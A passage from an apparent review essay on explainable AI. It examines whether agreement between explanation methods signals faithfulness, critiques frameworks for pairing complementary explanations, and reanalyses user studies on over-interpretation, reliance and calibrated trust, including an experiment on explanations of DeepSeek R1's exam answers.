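Agreement across models can mislead, as Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) show in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models to predict wine quality and kept the 27 whose error was within 15% of the lowest. LIME named the same top feature for practically all of them on every test input. Yet in 20% of tests, adding a fixed amount to that feature changed the prediction less than adding the same amount to LIME's *lowest*-ranked feature. This doesn't prove that LIME was wrong in those cases, because all 27 models consisted of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, and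 a fixed change can easily miss a step. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates in all the models or LIME makes different models look alike.

Disagreement wasn't a reliable guide in the study either. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' responses differed as this implied in only 34% of pairs on the wine data and 24% on the housing data.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods on the same language models, applying them to internal units instead of input features. It finds that the units both methods rank lowest are often safe to remove, though how useful their agreement is depends on the model.

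Directly testing whether agreement between explanation methods predicts faithfulness would require a good measure of faithfulness, and the existing measures conflict. *DocXEval* (2026) ranked methods for explaining document-reading models by several faithfulness metrics and compared the rankings. One metric had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with some of the others, while two had no correlation with any of the rest. Agreement between methods might therefore predict faithfulness by one metric but not by another.

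The choice of metric could by itself produce a correlation between agreement and faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess the explanation on each, and how to combine the assessments. If two methods and the test all alter inputs by setting features to zero, the methods will tend to agree and also do well on the test. The correlation would then come from the shared choice of zero.

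Models whose workings we know avoid part of this problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds tests from such models for simple images, tables and time series, and finds significant limitations in nine widely used methods. We could use similar models to test whether agreement is evidence that an explanation is right. For each prediction, we would choose a definite question, such as which features guarantee the output, and work out the answer from the model's formula. We would then run methods with different samples and baselines, and check whether they are right more often when they agree than when they disagree. Some of the models should resemble the lender's classifier, in which either of two separate sets of features is enough to guarantee the output, because methods that change one feature at a time are likely to be wrong together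 on such models.

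## What people conclude from several explanations

Two faithful explanations can still lead a reader to a false conclusion. The risk depends partly on which explanations the reader sees together, so a lender who wants to give an applicant two has to choose a pair that is unlikely to mislead.

### Choosing a pair

Xuan and colleagues start from what each kind of explanation leaves out, because people tend to fill the gaps with guesses. They list ten kinds of explanation, and the table shows five.

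| Kind | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each feature's contribution to one prediction | Interactions between features, and importance across all predictions |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would alter one prediction | How the same changes would affect other predictions |
| Rules or trees that imitate the model | An approximation of the model's overall behaviour | How good the approximation is, and how the features are related |
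| Global feature importance | Each feature's overall importance | Importance for a particular case, and interactions |
| Nearest neighbours | The training cases closest to the input | Patterns across the whole model |

One could simply warn people about the gaps. Xuan and colleagues object that a complete list of omissions would overwhelm most readers, and that a warning doesn't supply the missing information. They prefer to add a second explanation that meets four criteria:

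- Novelty: it adds something the original explanation lacks. For example, scores don't show whether a person's feature values are unusual, but a chart of the population does.
- Granularity: it can give a broader or more detailed view.
- Non-redundancy: it doesn't repeat too much.
- Coherency: it has enough in common with the original explanation for people to connect the two.

The framework's examples of granularity and coherency conflict. For granularity, it recommends showing which features matter most for house prices in general alongside what mattered for one house. For coherency, it warns against combining a counterfactual with a global ranking because one is about a single case and the other about the whole model, but the granularity example has the same difference in scope. Two rankings may be easier to connect than a ranking and a counterfactual, but the framework has no method for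 weighing the criteria against each other.

It does have three measures. Information richness, H(X), is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount that X and Y share, which the paper writes as H(X) ∩ H(Y). Information gain is what Y adds to X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

A good pair should have a small overlap, though not zero, and a large gain.

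The definitions given are not enough to calculate these measures. Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating richness from features such as an explanation's length or its number of features, but they give no formula. If richness is an amount, the intersection of two amounts is also undefined, since two explanations of equal length can share everything or nothing. The measures also don't account for the reader's mistakes, so a second explanation full of new facts has a large information gain even if none of those facts corrects the misunderstanding it was meant to correct.

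The approved applicant (1,1,1) can illustrate a computable version. Suppose she knows only that the classifier uses three yes-or-no features and approved her. She doesn't know the output for the other seven inputs, so 2^7 = 128 classifiers are possible. We can measure an explanation's information in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible classifiers.

The rule {3} gives her the output for (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), which is 3 bits. (Knowing that the rule is minimal adds very little, since this excludes only the classifier that approves everybody.) The counterfactual (0,1,0) gives her one refusal. If she also knows that the classifier refuses no closer input, she can infer that it approves the three inputs that differ from hers in one feature, which makes 4 bits. Two of those approvals, (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), already follow from the rule, so the overlap is 2 bits and the counterfactual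 adds the other 2. If she doesn't know that the counterfactual is the closest refused input, it gives her only 1 bit, which doesn't overlap with the rule because a rule covers only inputs with the original output.

This doesn't fit the claim that rules and counterfactuals are largely redundant. The measure's result is even stranger for scores and counterfactuals, the pair that Xuan and colleagues recommend. Only one of the 128 classifiers has the SHAP scores 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24 for this applicant, so the scores contain all 7 bits and a counterfactual adds none.

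Hardly anyone could work out the classifier from three fractions. Xuan and colleagues are right to count only intelligible information, but this makes their measures depend on what people can infer from an explanation, which we have to find out by experiment.

### The heart-risk example

Their main example, in which a patient sees both scores and a counterfactual, is easier to check with a specific model. Suppose a model gives 3 points for high cholesterol, 2 for high blood pressure and 2 for too little exercise, and classifies anyone with at least 4 points as high-risk. A patient with all three problems has 7 points. Relative to someone with none of these problems, the scores explaining the total are 3 for cholesterol, 2 for blood pressure and 2 for exercise. In one counterfactual, the patient has normal blood pressure and exercises enough, which leaves 3 points and a low-risk prediction.

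Xuan and colleagues expect each explanation to correct the mistake that the other invites. A patient who has seen only the counterfactual does learn from the scores that cholesterol matters. But the counterfactual doesn't correct the belief that lowering cholesterol is enough, because it shows only that a different change works. If the threshold were 5 points instead of 4, the patient could get the same two explanations, and lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. The two explanations would correct this belief only if the patient also knew that no single change works.

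A rule would settle the matter. High blood pressure and too little exercise guarantee a high-risk prediction whatever the cholesterol level if the threshold is 4, but not if it is 5. So the patient learns from the rule what won't work and from the counterfactual something that will. The complete list of rules and the complete list of contrastive explanations determine each other, but a single rule and a single counterfactual can complement each other, even when, as here, they mention the same features.

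### Examples that make a reason informative

An earlier method had a more precise definition of complementarity. Kanehira and Harada (2018), in *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, describe a system that classifies a picture, gives a short verbal reason such as "because the colour is red", and shows a few other pictures as examples. Words are efficient but abstract. Examples are concrete but ambiguous, since several pictures can have many things in common. Kanehira and Harada therefore look for examples that make the verbal reason more informative:

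I(y, s, D | x) = I(y, s | x, D) − I(y, s | x)

Here x is the picture, y the predicted class, s the verbal reason and D the set of examples. The first term on the right measures how much the reason reveals about the class once we have seen the examples, and the second measures how much it reveals without them. The difference is called interaction information.

Calculating it exactly would take far too long, so they train a neural network, the reasoner, to guess the class from the reason and the examples. The reasoner considers only examples that fit the reason and gives more weight to those that resemble the picture. Training then favours examples for which the reasoner is more confident of the class when given the actual reason than when given other possible reasons.

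Suppose the system assigns a bird to species A because its beak is red. If every example shows species A, the reasoner will answer A whatever reason it is given, with almost no exceptions. If its confidence is 0.9 with each reason, the ratio of its confidence with the beak reason to its average confidence is 1, and the logarithm of that ratio, which training is meant to increase, is 0. A better set of examples contains red-beaked birds of species A and birds of other species that share the bird's black wings or long tail. With these examples, only the beak reason leads to A. If the reasoner's confidence is 0.9 with that reason and 0.3 on average, the ratio is 3.

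This method gives a higher value to pairs whose parts work together, and a reason that adds nothing to the examples doesn't raise the value. The value can be computed because a network, the reasoner, replaces a person, but people may not reason like the network. A high value also doesn't show that the classifier used the colour of the beak, because the verbal reasons come from a separate network trained after the classifier. A pair can therefore lead reliably to the predicted class without being faithful to the classifier.

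### What people read into an explanation

The concern about gaps comes from an earlier experiment by Xuan and co-authors, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023; journal version 2025). They gave 200 people explanations of two transparent models, whose workings the researchers could inspect directly. The explanations were of four kinds: the model's structure, a picture of the boundary between its classes, counterfactuals, and feature importance. The researchers tested whether people understood what an explanation showed and recognised what it left open.

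People easily understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary, but they were especially likely to infer too much from them. Their confidence was a good guide to how well they had understood the information an explanation contained, but they were overconfident when they inferred things it didn't contain. Xuan and colleagues add that lay people often used a counterfactual or a picture of the decision boundary to infer how much each feature contributed, although neither contains this information.

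The lender's applicant could make the same mistake. The counterfactual (0,1,0) changes her income and her guarantor, so she might conclude that the two matter equally, although the guarantor's SHAP score is two and a half times that of income. The experiment is good evidence that such mistakes occur and that asking people how confident they are won't reveal them. It doesn't show whether a second explanation would correct them.

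People are also poor judges of which kind of explanation has helped them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the program's behaviour, and had to pick the program's goal. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

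| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Verbal description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Participants' accuracy did not correlate with their ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how easy it made the task. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but more often wrong with the verbal descriptions of the next action. With the heat maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think people looked at what had influenced the program and asked which goal would make those things important to a human player.

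A heat map concerns the program's next action, but participants had to answer a question about its long-term goal, so the low scores don't show that the heat maps were unfaithful. This is another case of over-interpretation, though here the task forced people into it. Participants saw the four kinds of explanation one at a time, so the study also can't show whether a video and a heat map together would have worked better than the video alone.

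### Counterfactuals and "because" statements

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in *Features of Explainability*. They told 127 people about an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five features: units drunk, weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full.

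Participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another also saw what the researchers call causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only the correct answer. All participants then guessed for 40 more people without feedback. The last two rows of the table are sums of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

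| | Counterfactual | "Because" statement | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct guesses | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made about four more correct guesses out of 80 than the control group, which was the only statistically significant difference in accuracy. On satisfaction and trust, the only significant difference was that people rated counterfactuals higher than "because" statements. They preferred counterfactuals even though the study found no significant difference in accuracy between these two groups.

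These findings don't show that counterfactuals are better than rules, since the "because" statements are not rules. A rule would be that 4 units put John over the limit whatever his weight. The "because" statements only name a feature whose value he already knew. A counterfactual includes that value and also one on the other side of the limit, so we might have expected a larger advantage. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that general rules could have different effects.

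They also describe an earlier study of a simulated insulin app, which did use rules. People who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the app's decisions better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

That kind of mistake couldn't occur in the drink-driving experiment, because the researchers counted the app's answer as correct every time. The experiment measured how much people said they trusted the app, but not whether they relied on it when they should. Measuring that requires some of the predictions to be wrong.

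### Explanations that argue against the prediction

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, used predictions that were often wrong. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. All of them saw the same predictions from the same model, which was right about 12 of the reviews and wrong about 8. The four groups, of about 45 people each, differed in what came with the prediction:

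- nothing else
- LIME's highlighting of the words that supported the prediction
- this highlighting, together with the opposite prediction of a second model and the words that supported it
- LIME's highlighting of the words for and against the prediction, all from the original model

Reingold and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person agreed with. People who saw the second model overrelied significantly less than people who saw one supporting explanation. They also overrelied less than people who saw both sides of the original model's explanation, so the effect didn't come just from seeing words highlighted on both sides. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Stated trust was lowest among people who saw the second model.

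The researchers conclude that dissenting explanations may help people calibrate their trust. They argue, correctly, that accuracy would have fallen if people had only become more likely to reject correct predictions. But unchanged accuracy isn't a sign of better judgement either. Suppose people agreed with 70% of the eight wrong predictions after one explanation, and with 50% after seeing the dissenting explanation. They would make 1.6 fewer errors on those reviews. If their overall accuracy stayed the same, they must have made 1.6 more errors on the other twelve by rejecting correct predictions.

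The results might even be explained by people agreeing less often with every prediction, right or wrong. If someone's agreement falls by 20 percentage points for both kinds, their accuracy in this task falls by only 4 points, which an experiment of this size could miss. The drop is so small because the model was right about only 12 of the 20 reviews.

The design also couldn't help people much in telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers chose reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the second model contradicted the first every time, and it was wrong more often than right. In ordinary use, two good models agree on most cases (these two disagreed on about 10% of the full set of test reviews), and a rare disagreement would be a more useful warning. Finally, no group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so knowing that another model disagreed could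 have had the same effect as seeing the highlighted words.

### Arguments for and against a language model's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested a similar idea on language models. High-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

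Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Two saw R1's reasoning, one in full and the other as a summary by another model. The last two saw arguments that a third model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it. The table shows how often people accepted answers. The "Gap" column, which isn't in the paper, is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted.

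| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

Every kind of explanation that Palod and colleagues tested widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, compared with showing the answer alone. The full reasoning did as well as two-sided arguments, and summaries of the reasoning also made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

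They also claim that only two-sided arguments reduced false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 40.9% with two-sided arguments and 47.3% with the answer alone, but it was also below 47.3% in the other three conditions, ranging from 41.9% to 43.9%.

The arguments for the answer come closest to the description of explanations that persuade without informing. They made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and people found them the most helpful. But they still widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The largest difference in how often people accepted wrong answers was 11 points, between one-sided and two-sided arguments. With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, chance alone would produce a difference of that size more than one time in ten.

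The benefit may also depend on what people already know. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, they were most accurate with two-sided arguments (64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). On problems they said they couldn't solve, they were most accurate with the full reasoning (58.9%, compared with 56.7% for two-sided arguments and 46.7% for the answer alone). These subgroups are even smaller, so the ranking is weak evidence.

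Two-sided arguments like these don't explain the model the way rules or scores do. DeepSeek V3 had to produce reasons against every answer, including the right ones. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes it might have made, such as forgetting a factor of 1/2. Readers can use an objection like this to decide where to check, but it isn't evidence that anything is wrong.

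### More trust and better-placed trust

These experiments measure trust in different ways. Ratings show how much people say they trust a system, while agreement with its predictions shows how much they act on that trust. Neither measure shows whether the trust is well placed. To find out, we have to compare how often people accept right predictions with how often they accept wrong ones. If an explanation raises or lowers both rates by ten percentage points, it has changed how much people trust the system but not how well they tell right predictions from wrong ones.

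By this standard, the hotel-review experiment shows lower trust but doesn't establish that the trust was better placed. The exam experiment suggests a small, uncertain improvement for all four kinds of explanation. The drink-driving experiment can't show whether trust was better placed.

Ratings of single explanations are also poor evidence of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw each explanation in isolation found a language model's responses equally trustworthy whether or not the explanation was faithful. Showing people both explanations may not help them notice the difference, since data scientists who faced conflicting explanations often chose the one that matched their intuition.

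None of the experiments above varied only whether explanations agreed. Reingold and colleagues came closest, because every group judged the same predictions, which kept their correctness fixed. But no group saw a second model that agreed with the first, so we can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of seeing a second model. The two models also disagreed on the prediction itself, whereas two explanations can name different features and still support the same prediction.

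Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on a language model's incorrect answers. That is encouraging, but an inconsistency in an answer may show that something is false, whereas a rule and a set of scores that name different features may both be true.

A direct test would show all participants the same predictions, half of them wrong, each with two faithful explanations. One group would see pairs that name the same features, and the other would see pairs that name different ones. I suspect the first group would accept more predictions, including wrong ones. This would be a mistake, because agreement between explanations is at best evidence about what the model did. If a model refuses a loan because of a data-entry error, every faithful explanation may point to the same false entry.

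### Combined in practice, rarely tested as a combination

People who build real systems often combine explanations. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working healthcare system. Most participants had medical training.

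Of the 82 studies, 55 used a single explanation method, 23 used several methods in one system, and only four explicitly compared methods. Feature importance appeared in 58 studies and was the only kind of explanation in 36 of them. Rules appeared in 10 studies and counterfactuals in eight, and six studies in each group also used another kind of explanation. So counterfactuals and rules are fairly rare in this field, but doctors who see them usually see another kind of explanation too.

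If doctors like a system that shows scores, similar patients and a counterfactual, we still don't know whether the counterfactual helped, made no difference or misled them. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who saw each explanation alone with people who saw them together. Some of the 23 studies may have compared versions of their systems, but the small number of explicit comparisons suggests such tests are uncommon. Many studies were also too small to detect a modest benefit. Of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

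The choice of what to measure is another obstacle. The review lists 29 studies that measured trust, which the reviewers define as "perceived confidence in a system's competence". It lists two that measured reliance and only one that measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning.
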